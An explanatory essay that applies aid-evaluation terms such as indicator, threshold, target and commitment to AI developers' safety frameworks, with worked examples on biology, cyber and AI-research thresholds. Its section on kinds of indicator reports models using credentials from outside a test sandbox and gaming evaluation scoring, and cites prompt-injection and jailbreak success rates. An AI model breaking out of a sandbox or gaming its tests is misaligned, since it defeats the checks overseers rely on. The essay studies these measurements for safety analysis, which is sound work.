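# Indicators, Targets and Milestones in AI Developers' Safety Frameworks

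## What safety frameworks are and the terms used to describe them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will check whether its most capable models could cause severe harm, and what it will do if they could. Examples of such harm include helping someone build a biological weapon and automating attacks on critical infrastructure. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its a Frontier Safety Framework. Most risk management of this kind is voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law.

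A single safety framework contains several kinds of statements. For example, one sentence names a test that the company runs, another gives a result that would call for stronger protection, and a third describes research that the company hopes to finish. These statements look alike, and people confuse them. A newspaper may report a test score as though it were a level of risk, and a company may present the launch of a project as though it were a result. Aid agencies faced much the same confusion more than twenty years ago and developed a vocabulary to deal with it. That vocabulary works well for AI with a couple of added terms.

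### From threat model to decision

A framework's reasoning starts from a threat model, a specific account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. For example, a person with some basic scientific training might want to make a known biological weapon but lack the skill to do it alone. The developer then asks what a model would have to be able to do for this person to succeed. Google DeepMind derives its thresholds this way, according to excerpts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then looks for the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to complete one of them.

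A threshold is a level that calls for a stated response when a model reaches it. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR compared, a model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 gave them.

The developer then tests the model. It may compare the model's answers to questions with those of experts, or run an uplift trial, in which some participants attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. Testers also have to try to get the model's best performance, an effort called elicitation, because a poor score may only reflect a badly written prompt. After testing, the company makes a determination, its formal judgement on whether the model has reached the threshold.

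If a model has reached a capability level that the framework treats as dangerous, the company needs safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them has the model. Others, such as filters that block dangerous requests, limit what people can do with the model after release. The last step is deciding whether to train or release the model. OpenAI does not release a model at its "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At its "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In biology, "Critical" includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

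Companies are supposed to decide all this before they build the model. A company that chose the level afterwards, when it had the test results and a launch date was close, could set it slightly above whatever the model had scored.

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added safeguards under their frameworks because tests before release could not rule out that new models would help people create biological weapons. The safeguards were tighter security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, interim update of the *International AI Safety Report*). Nobody had established that the models could give such help, so the companies acted more cautiously than if they had waited for proof that a model had reached the relevant capability level.

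Some frameworks lack parts of this sequence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading developers, describes the general rule in *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Under this rule, a company that finds a capability above its threshold and has no effective safeguard takes appropriate action, such as restricting further development and public release until it has one. The Forum wrote that all existing frameworks contained this rule, but only a handful of firms had a framework at the time. By December 2025, METR was comparing twelve frameworks. All twelve covered deployment safeguards, nine had capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions for halting development. Those eight included all four frameworks that the Forum had cited as examples, but only four of the other eight.

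Developers' tests also don't directly measure the risks they worry about. The Frontier Model Forum describes capability thresholds as a proxy for risk. A model capable of helping an attacker might still pose little risk if its weights are protected from theft and its filters work.

### Where the frameworks came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, and OpenAI followed in December with the first version of its Preparedness Framework. The practice went from a habit of a few firms to something like an industry norm because of the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, an intergovernmental meeting at which sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish their own frameworks, to take advice on their thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where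 appropriate, and to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking that a company follows its framework. Four more companies have joined since.

Twenty companies had signed by the end of 2025, and METR counted twelve with a published policy: the three already named, along with Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Bengio and colleagues also counted "at least 12" and reported that the number more than doubled during 2025. There is no firm figure for October 2026, but it is probably at least twelve, since laws such as California's Senate Bill 53 now require large developers to publish a framework.

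### The vocabulary of the logical framework

Aid programmes bring together donors, governments and charities that often do not share a language, and they need to agree on what counts as success. A working party on aid evaluation at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) produced the *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results Based Management* (2002) to reduce "terminological confusion". The current definitions are in the second edition, which is available with an Arabic translation as OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024).

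Programme staff meet these terms mostly in the logical framework, or logframe, a table that shows what a project will do, what should result and how the results will be checked. Britain's aid ministry, the Department for International Development (DFID), required one for nearly every project. The older form had a single box for "objectively verifiable indicators", where staff wrote the measure, the starting point and the goal together. DFID's *Guidance on using the revised Logical Framework* (2011) records that, for a project's direct products, this box was often the worst-completed part of the form. In 2009 the ministry split the box into indicator, baseline and target, and added milestones.

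An *indicator* is a quantity or observation that people track, defined without specifying which value would be good. DFID's example of a bad indicator states how many children will have had a measles vaccination by 2012. The better version is the number of one-year-olds vaccinated against measles. Similarly, the indicator should be "primary enrolment", not "increased primary enrolment". UK Aid Match's *UKAM logframe guidance* (2020), written for charities that apply to a government fund, also states that an indicator should not presume a direction of change. If the definition includes the hoped-for direction, there is no place to record a result that goes the other way.

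Many indicators are proxies for things that nobody can measure directly. UK Aid Match, for example, suggests the average number of assault victims admitted to emergency rooms as an indicator of violent crime levels. OECD/IsDB describe all indicators as "always approximate only" and say they need interpretation even when the measurement is accurate.

The *baseline* is the value of an indicator at the start, or its value without the thing under assessment. Without a baseline, as DFID points out, nobody can test a claim to have improved maternal mortality by 10%. Aid projects mostly use the word in the first sense. AI developers often need the second, because they want to know what a model adds to what people could already do. For example, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as a baseline, and Google DeepMind compares expected harm with a baseline without generative AI.

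A *target* is a value or result someone intends to reach, normally by a date. A *milestone* is a point on the way, fixed by a date, an event or an intermediate value, at which people check progress or make a decision. In one of DFID's specimen tables, the indicator is the number of health professionals trained on a new curriculum. For nurses, the number starts at 4 in 2008, with a milestone of 15 for 2009 and a target of 34 for the end of 2010. DFID thinks of milestones as an early-warning system, which is a good reason not to put them all near the end.

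The next terms describe a chain of cause and effect. An *activity* is work that people do, regardless of the result. An *output* is what the activity produces, and an *outcome* is the change in the world that the output was meant to bring about. An *impact* is a wider change beyond the outcome, to which the project only contributes. According to DFID, activities will create the outputs, and outputs will achieve the outcome, if the assumptions at each step hold. In its education example, the output is new schools, the outcome is more children completing school and the impact is higher literacy. Building schools does not ensure that more children complete school, so each link needs its own evidence. OECD/IsDB add that outputs are within the control of the team doing the work. They do not make that claim for outcomes, which is presumably one reason why organisations prefer to report outputs.

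*Threshold* is one of two terms that matter a great deal for AI but have no entry in the OECD glossary. It means a level that calls for a stated response when reached. The omission is understandable, because aid programmes measure progress towards something good, whereas safety frameworks are mostly about avoiding something bad, which requires people to know when to act. People sometimes also set an *alert threshold*, a lower level that gives them time to prepare.

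The other missing word is *commitment*, a statement that the developer will do something, so that not doing it is a breach. A target is weaker. DFID, for example, allowed staff to change the target for a project's outcome while the project was running, with approval from a director or deputy director.

### A measles programme

An example from outside AI puts all the terms to work. The figures are invented.

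A health ministry wants to protect children against measles. Its indicator is the share of children vaccinated. The baseline, measured in 2026, is 62%. The target is 90% by 2030, with a milestone of 75% by 2028. The main activity is training nurses to give the vaccine. The output is 400 nurses who have passed the course, and the intended outcome is that a larger share of children are protected. The ministry also tracks the number of measles cases in each district. The threshold is five cases in a district, which triggers an emergency vaccination campaign there. The alert threshold is two cases, at which the ministry sends a team to investigate and moves vaccine stocks closer. The ministry's commitment is its public promise to begin any emergency campaign within three days of the fifth case.

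Suppose coverage is 71% in 2028, so the ministry has missed its milestone. Coverage has risen by nine points in two years, and at that pace it will reach 80% in 2030, ten points short of the target. All 400 nurses have finished their training, so the activity took place and the output exists. Perhaps an assumption has failed, such as the assumption that clinics have working refrigerators for the vaccine. The ministry hasn't broken a promise by missing the milestone, but it should find out why it did and change its plan.

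In the same month, a district with 93% coverage reports its fifth case. The district is already past the national target, but the threshold still applies, so the campaign has to start. If the ministry waits a fortnight, it breaches its commitment.

A target is a level to reach, while a threshold is a level that should prompt a response. The ministry would succeed by reaching 90% coverage and need not do anything further. Five cases would be a reason to act that day, but little evidence of whether the programme as a whole is working. Someone who mistook the threshold for a target might see four cases in a district as a success, and it is easy to make the same mistake about an AI model that tests just below a threshold.

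### Sorting a sentence

Sentences in frameworks often combine two kinds of statement. OpenAI's rule for "High" models pairs a threshold, the "High" level, with a commitment not to release models that reach it without adequate safeguards. Magic, a developer of coding models, committed to developing detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before it deployed its frontier coding models. This is a commitment to an activity, with a deadline set by an event rather than a date. xAI describes its framework as an outline of thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize". Although the framework contains many numbers, that statement is not a commitment, because nothing xAI does could make it false.

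The table applies the same check to each kind of statement.

| Kind of statement | Question it answers | What would make it false | What follows from a miss or a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What do they track? | Nobody measures it | Nothing, as it has no level to miss or cross |
| Baseline | Where did things stand at the start, or without the model? | The value was different | Nothing directly, though every later comparison depends on it |
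| Threshold | At what level does someone have to act? | No response goes with that level | The stated response falls due |
| Target | What do they intend to reach, and by when? | They do not intend to reach it | A shortfall to explain, but no breach |
| Milestone | When do they check progress or decide? | No check or decision falls due then | A review, and perhaps a new plan |
| Activity | What work do they do? | The work did not take place | The output comes late or not at all |
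| Output | What did the work produce? | The product does not exist | The outcome becomes less likely |
| Outcome | What changed in the world? | Nothing changed, or something else caused the change | Doubt about the reasoning behind the plan |
| Commitment | What have they promised to do? | They do not do it | A breach |

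## Indicators: what developers measure

A complete indicator specifies the property of interest, the test used as a proxy for it, the unit, the elicitation method, the model version and the uncertainty. "Knowledge of biology" is a property but not yet an indicator. If one team tested a model for it with multiple-choice questions and another asked the model for laboratory plans, their results would not be comparable.

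The model version can change what a score means. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable's filters block a biology request, another model, Opus 5, answers instead. A biology score for Fable 5.2 could therefore partly reflect Opus 5's answers.

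### One biology exercise, part by part

Developers report their tests of a new model in a system card. The card for Mythos 5.2 includes an exercise on biological and chemical risk, and the blogger Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic used the exercise to test whether the model had reached CB-2, its threshold for help with novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, describes CB-2 as functionally replacing the rare expert talent that is the limiting factor in developing such weapons.

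Participants used the model on a problem about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, presumably chosen as harmless substitutes for weapons work. Graders then scored the reports.

| Part of the indicator | Stated | Missing from the quoted results |
|---|---|---|
| Property of interest | Whether the model can replace rare experts | Nothing essential |
| Test | Reports written with the model's help, then graded | Results from people working without the model |
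| Unit | Feasibility out of 10, working days to reproduce the work, share of participants | How the graders combined their marks into one score |
| Elicitation | A 16-hour task, with some trouble from the product and its tools | How much practice participants had with the model |
| Model version | Mythos 5.2 | Whether any safeguards were active |
| Uncertainty | The number of participants | A range around the other figures, and how far graders agreed |

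The two measures could give opposite impressions of the risk. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report produced with any model so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

The comparison with working unaided is also based on opinion. The graders estimated the 15 days, and 13 of 16 participants on the bacteriophage problem said they could not have finished in time without the model. Even if their answers are accurate, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 57% to 93%.

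Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not reached CB-2, but asks what higher number would have changed the decision. This is a fair question about the threshold, but an indicator can be complete without specifying that number.

Uncertainty matters most when a result falls close to a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a sustained doubling of the pace of development that it can attribute to AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that internal measures did not show such a doubling. Mowshowitz cites a later estimate by METR of about 1.9 times, potentially up to 3, so the range extends past the threshold. That estimate was for a different, internal model, so it doesn't show whether any model on sale meets the threshold.

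### Five kinds of indicator

Capability indicators measure what a model can do. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. Testers disable safeguards because a refusal would be evidence about the safeguards rather than the model's ability.

Propensity indicators measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The newest version is better at finding vulnerabilities but less inclined to break out, so a measure of one can't replace a measure of the other. The 3.1% figure also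 doesn't estimate how often the model would break out in ordinary work, because most of the scenarios could be solved only by breaking out.

Outside companies measure propensities too. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models, tracks 17 indicators, including how often a model games a task's scoring without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan used 25 scenarios and presumably ran each many times to get a rate as low as 0.8%, but repeated runs of the same scenarios are still weak evidence about a new kind of situation.

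Safeguard indicators measure how well a developer's protections work. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. The drop could mean fewer false alarms or more missed attacks. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the number of blocked requests can't establish this. A useful safeguard indicator includes both the share of attacks that succeed and the share of legitimate requests that the filter blocks.

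Gray Swan measures the first of these for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Across 15 attacks, the success rate was 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% against Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic also reports the severity of the worst jailbreak (a technique for getting past safeguards) that anyone has found. It had found no critical jailbreak for Opus 5.5, though how reassuring that is depends on how thorough the search was. In November 2026, Anthropic published a paper arguing that how often a model refuses single prompts may not show how it behaves in real use, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A user who is refused can rephrase the request over several turns.

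The outline in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 covers threats and safeguards in separate parts.

Security indicators should measure how hard it is to steal a model, but developers mostly publish lists of protections. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, lists encryption, approval by more than one person and detailed logs. Such a list doesn't measure how often attackers get in. A security level comes closer, because it grades defences by the kinds of attacker they should stop. According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework recommends a level for each misuse threshold, on a scale from the research organisation RAND.

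Incident indicators record what happens when people, including the developer's own staff, run the model. OpenAI gathers reports from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. These counts also need careful interpretation, because better monitoring can raise the number of known incidents while the number that occur falls.

### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before the harm occurs, while a lagging indicator records the harm, or something close to it, afterwards. In the measles programme, vaccination coverage is a leading indicator and the number of cases is a lagging one.

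Capability scores are leading indicators. Scaling laws, which relate the computing power used in training to a model's performance, let a developer look further ahead. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends using them before training to predict which thresholds a model will cross. This gives the developer the most time to prepare, although the developer still has to test the trained model. The paper also recommends tracking real incidents after release, because they are closer to the harm itself and may show that the earlier risk model was too optimistic.

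Anthropic used a lagging indicator in rating misalignment risk, the risk that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. In September 2026 the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm as "low" instead of "very low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, rather than a new test score, had made it less certain. The incidents were lagging indicators because they followed the behaviour that caused them, but they could also be leading indicators of something worse.

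For the most severe harms, lagging indicators come too late to be the main defence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would remove the chance to learn from accidents as other industries did. Lagging indicators are still useful for checking leading ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures don't change, somebody should review the model.

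### Pairing risk indicators with control indicators

Most frameworks tie safeguards to capabilities without working out how much risk remains. Campos and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, propose starting with a risk tolerance, the amount of risk that society will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, a scenario can replace it. One of their examples is a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the tolerance, as in aviation, where the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Until regulators do so for AI, companies should set and document their own.

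Developers next build a risk model, which is a threat model with an estimate for each step. They use it to set thresholds on two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable proxy for risk, usually a capability score. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable proxy for how well safeguards work, such as the number of jailbroken interactions per month. Once an AI model reaches the KRI threshold, its safeguards have to reach the matching KCI threshold. If they can't, development stops until they can.

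Developers should derive the test from the risk model. Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. A test built from such tasks would have real-world meaning from the start.

Let R(c, s) be the yearly probability of the harm when a model scores c and its safeguards have strength s. R rises with c and falls with s. For a tolerance T, the developer needs the smallest s for which R(c, s) ≤ T. Any two of c, s and T determine the third. Campos and colleagues add that few safeguards exist for the most serious risks, so in practice s is often more or less fixed and developers can only vary c.

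Their example of a paired key risk indicator (KRI) and key control indicator (KCI) uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. If a model solves 60% of them, the developer has to maintain security level 3 to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. The original sentence is slightly garbled, but this is presumably what it means. The KRI threshold is 60%, the KCI threshold is level 3, and the risk tolerance is a 1% yearly chance of that damage.

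Campos and colleagues call the example fictional and don't give the risk model behind it, but some invented figures can show what it would have to contain. Suppose a thief who steals a model that scores 60% has a 20% chance of causing that much damage within a year. To keep the yearly risk below 1%, the yearly probability of theft has to stay below 5% (0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01). If level 2 holds theft to 15% and level 3 holds it to 4%, the developer needs level 3. If the next model scores 80% and the thief's chance doubles to 40%, the limit on theft falls to 2.5%, and level 3 is no longer enough.

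The calculation assumes that theft is the only route to damage. If ordinary users could also cause damage, the 1% would have to cover both routes, and the developer would need a second KCI for its misuse filters. Campos and colleagues describe the tolerance as a budget for a similar reason, though they mostly discuss dividing it among capabilities.

A threshold of 60% also depends on a well-specified score. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on Cybench as 60% in one passage and 55% in another. Only the 60% score would require level 3.

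The proposal's main strength is that it puts the accepted risk in writing, where outsiders can object to it. A company that states no tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve frameworks they assessed scored below 25% on defining a tolerance. However, they did the study at SaferAI and used criteria based on this proposal. The frameworks' median overall score of 18% therefore measures how far companies are from the proposal and does not directly measure how dangerous their models are.

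The weak point is R. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot rigorously demonstrate that a KCI threshold keeps risk within the tolerance.

### Thresholds that go by the name of indicators

The Future of Life Institute applied this vocabulary to the frameworks of 2025 and listed CBRN-3, CBRN-4, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 as Anthropic's key risk indicators. But these were thresholds, levels of capability in weapons and automated AI research at which a model needed stronger safeguards. The indicators would have been whatever Anthropic measured to find out whether a model had reached them.

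The Institute did the same with OpenAI's levels, and for Meta it applied the label to threat scenarios. Elsewhere in the comparison, it described Anthropic's levels as the upper bound of acceptable risk under existing safeguards, which makes them sound like a tolerance too.

The label matters because it can hide the lack of a measurement. A KRI is measurable by definition, so a reader who sees an entry under "key risk indicator" will assume that a measurement exists, when the framework may only describe a worrying level. The Institute itself noted that Anthropic's "indicators" were mostly "not directly measurable" and had no clear mapping to specific tests. xAI was an exception because it set numerical limits on named tests. DFID had similar trouble with the single box on its old form.

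The Institute has some excuse, because the source of the terms is inconsistent. One version of the summary by Campos and colleagues introduces KRIs and KCIs as pairs of "thresholds", and the glossary of *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* defines KCIs as "measurable targets". It is better to separate the indicators from their thresholds, as another version of the summary does, so that the Cybench score is the KRI and 60% is its threshold.

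### From a test score to a risk

Suppose a model answers difficult questions about virology better than most virologists. It doesn't follow that a biological attack has become more likely. To get there, one needs further premises:

- The ability carries over from answering questions to the work itself, including work by hand in a laboratory.
- The model adds something to what people could already get from textbooks, search engines or colleagues.
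- People who intend harm can get this help, because they can evade the filters or have the weights.
- The help removes an obstacle that was actually holding them back.
- Enough of them try, and other defences fail often enough, to change the expected harm.

Any of these can fail while the test score stays the same. If the real obstacle is obtaining a pathogen, for example, better answers about virology may make little difference.

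Murray, Quarks and colleagues use such premises to calculate the expected yearly damage from cyberattacks as N × A × P × D, where N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from a successful attempt. P is the product of the probabilities of completing each step, because an attacker has to complete them all.

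In another example with invented numbers, an attack with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success if the earlier steps succeed, works about 3% of the time. If a model raises every step to 60%, the attack works nearly 8% of the time, about two and a half times as often. If it raises only one step to 60%, the attack is just 1.2 times as likely to work. If one step remains practically impossible, improving the others doesn't help.

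The researchers built nine attack scenarios and estimated how performance on the Cybench and BountyBench tests would change each factor. With the best AI systems of late 2025, expected damage rose in seven scenarios and fell in two (state espionage and ransomware against large companies). The estimates suggested that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. Part of the fall may be an artefact, because the estimators gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline.

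Those estimators were language models playing the part of experts. Nine human experts worked through only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies, and expected much larger increases in risk, by a factor that could exceed ten. The test scores were the same, so the difference came entirely from the other premises. The largest increase under the AI of the time was in phishing, a form of deception that neither test measures. All nine scenarios assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to the model's dangerous capabilities, which leaves out the effect of safeguards. Murray and colleagues sensibly advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

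OpenAI describes its automated evaluations as proxies and states that passing one does not establish that a model has reached a threshold. Some can help to show that a model has not reached the threshold, because a model that can't answer basic questions about a weapon probably can't guide someone through making one. OpenAI then uses expert red-teaming and other evidence to examine models that do well.

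Ruling out a capability requires an upper limit on what the model can do, but a test only shows what testers managed to get out of it. OpenAI treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on capability and therefore adds safety margins. A low score is reassuring only to the extent that the testers tried hard and the margin is wide enough.

Test scores are also useful because developers can obtain them before release and repeat the test on the next model, whereas they can count victims only afterwards. An unnecessary safeguard costs money and annoys users, but this is far less serious than missing a weapons capability. Developers are therefore justified in acting on a high score without proof that risk has risen, though not in reporting the score as the size of the risk. Scores also tend to lose their meaning once developers aim for them, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

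A developer can instead state the missing premises and defend them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does this for misalignment, moving from a threat model through eight claims to an overall rating. Two of the claims are that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Another is that the threat modelling is sufficient, which no test score could establish.

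## Thresholds: how they are written and how exact they should be

A developer turns an indicator into a threshold by choosing a level and attaching a response to it. Developers disagree about what the level should apply to and how precise its description should be.

### What a threshold can apply to

Training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model, is the easiest measure to use for a threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's Senate Bill 53 covers models above 10²⁶. A developer can work out the number before training starts, and outsiders can often estimate it.

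Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, though, and it becomes less reliable over time. If training methods become three times as efficient every year, a developer can match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations two years later with a ninth of the compute, far below the Californian threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before.

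Developers therefore use compute mostly to decide when to test. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that from October 2024 the company required a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra compute. The company also required one after six months of improvements to a trained model.

A capability threshold applies to what a model can do or help someone do. METR defines it as a level at which a specific capability would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. A developer can test for it before release, but the threshold does not account for the effect of safeguards.

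An outcome threshold applies to harm, such as the five measles cases that trigger an emergency campaign, but AI developers can't wait for the first few mass-casualty attacks before they respond. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta instead works backwards from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. It develops threat scenarios that could lead to each outcome and assesses how much a model would contribute to any of them. Meta's reason is that the outcomes it wants to prevent change more slowly than the capabilities of particular models. That seems right, but its staff still have to measure capabilities to judge the contribution, so the approach differs less from a capability threshold than the name "outcome threshold" suggests.

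A risk threshold, such as the risk tolerance that Campos and colleagues propose, applies to the probability of a given harm over a period. This kind of threshold is closest to what people care about, because the probability depends on both the model and its safeguards. That probability is also the hardest measure to estimate, and none of the capability definitions that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta use includes one.

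Anthropic also has what it calls a usage threshold. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. A company could cross this threshold without training a new model, by giving an existing one more access.

### The current definitions

Biological and chemical weapons allow the closest comparison, because all four companies have thresholds for them. The table uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (July 2026), version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and the second versions of OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks.

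| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help makes possible | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Making known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model runs laboratory equipment itself | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or making a regulated or new one without human intervention | None given in the definition |
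| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with, for example, a science degree | Making or obtaining, and using, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | None given in the definition |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Work that would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Meta, High | Small groups with little skill, or skilled groups with more resources | A substantial contribution to any of five threat scenarios | A world without general-purpose AI |

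The dates in the last column matter because a baseline fixed in 2021 or 2023 shows the total increase in help. If a company compared each model only with the one before it, every step could look small while the total grew large. The choice of year matters too, because a model that only matched the best systems of 2023 would add nothing by Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons but could add a good deal by OpenAI's.

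Google's wording looks like a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, which is the probability of harm multiplied by its size, but Google puts no number on either. The other definitions depend on words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "substantially". The companies are more exact about the size of the harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Anthropic compares the harm from novel weapons with that of COVID-19.

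Meta's Critical level is difficult to apply for a different reason. A model reaches it if continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or if deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. But Meta describes its thresholds as assessments of risk before mitigation, and nobody can assess the second condition without considering mitigations.

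For loss of control, Meta defines outcomes as failures of control rather than harms. These include losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. In one scenario for the first outcome, test performance consistently fails to predict behaviour in deployment. Meta could check for this by comparing its test results with its monitoring records, which is more practical than trying to list every way an uncontrolled AI might cause a catastrophe.

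Google's latest revision changed the role of some thresholds more than their wording. Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) contained two levels for misalignment, but Google described them as illustrative and set no criteria for accepting the risk. In version 3.1, Google dropped the higher level and kept the lower one with nearly the same wording. A model reaches this lower level when Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. The level is now a "tracked capability level", with criteria for accepting the risk. Google DeepMind (2025) had presented version 3.0 as a sharpening of its critical capability levels, and version 3.1 did not change the definition for weapons.

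Google also added a tracked level for weapons that could do significant but not severe harm. This level has its own response, proportionate to the smaller risk, so it is a threshold and not just a warning that a critical level is near.

### The wording and the test cut-off

OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity includes models that automate entire operations against "reasonably hardened targets". No test can directly show that a model meets this description, because someone has to decide which targets count and how often the model must succeed. The developer also has to set a cut-off, the score on a particular test that it will treat as a sign that the model may have reached the threshold.

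OpenAI distinguishes capability levels from test cut-offs more clearly than the other companies do. It calls its definitions of the High and Critical levels "capability thresholds" and the cut-offs on its automated tests "indicative thresholds", which it sets before testing. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, then considers the scores together with the other evidence. If the scores stay below the cut-offs for a level, the group may conclude that the model has not reached that capability threshold.

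This separation lets a company replace a test that has become too easy without rewriting its policy. But it also lets a company change how strict a threshold is without changing its wording. Suppose a developer raises a cut-off from 50% to 70% after learning that the test was easier than expected. This may well be the right decision, but someone who reads only the framework won't know about it.

A better cut-off or a more accurate test can't fix a threshold set at the wrong level, because it only shows more reliably whether a model has reached that level. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy and sustain itself without human help. In 2024 the company concluded that the capabilities it had described didn't call for the stronger safeguards attached to them, so it replaced the threshold with a checkpoint at which it would test further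 and speed up its preparations.

### Anthropic's doubling of progress

Anthropic introduced a threshold for automated AI research in October 2024 and has changed it four times since. A model reaches the current version if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times what they cost. A model also reaches it if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which Anthropic takes to mean double the normal rate, and automated research plausibly has a lot to do with it.

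Version 3.0 described this acceleration as fitting two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that readers found this ambiguous, because it could mean that AI capabilities advance twice as fast or that AI makes each researcher twice as productive. Version 3.1 specifies that it refers to the pace of progress in capabilities.

The two readings differ much more than they seem to. In the policy's example, compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two normal years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so progress at double the rate means an 81-fold increase in one year. More generally, if effective compute normally grows by a factor of *g* in a year, progress at *k* times the normal rate means growth by a factor of *gᵏ*.

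| Growth in effective compute in a year | Rate of progress compared with normal | One way to get there |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 1 | Compute triples and efficiency triples |
| 18-fold | 1.3 | Growth is twice the usual ninefold |
| 27-fold | 1.5 | Compute triples, and efficiency improves at twice the usual rate |
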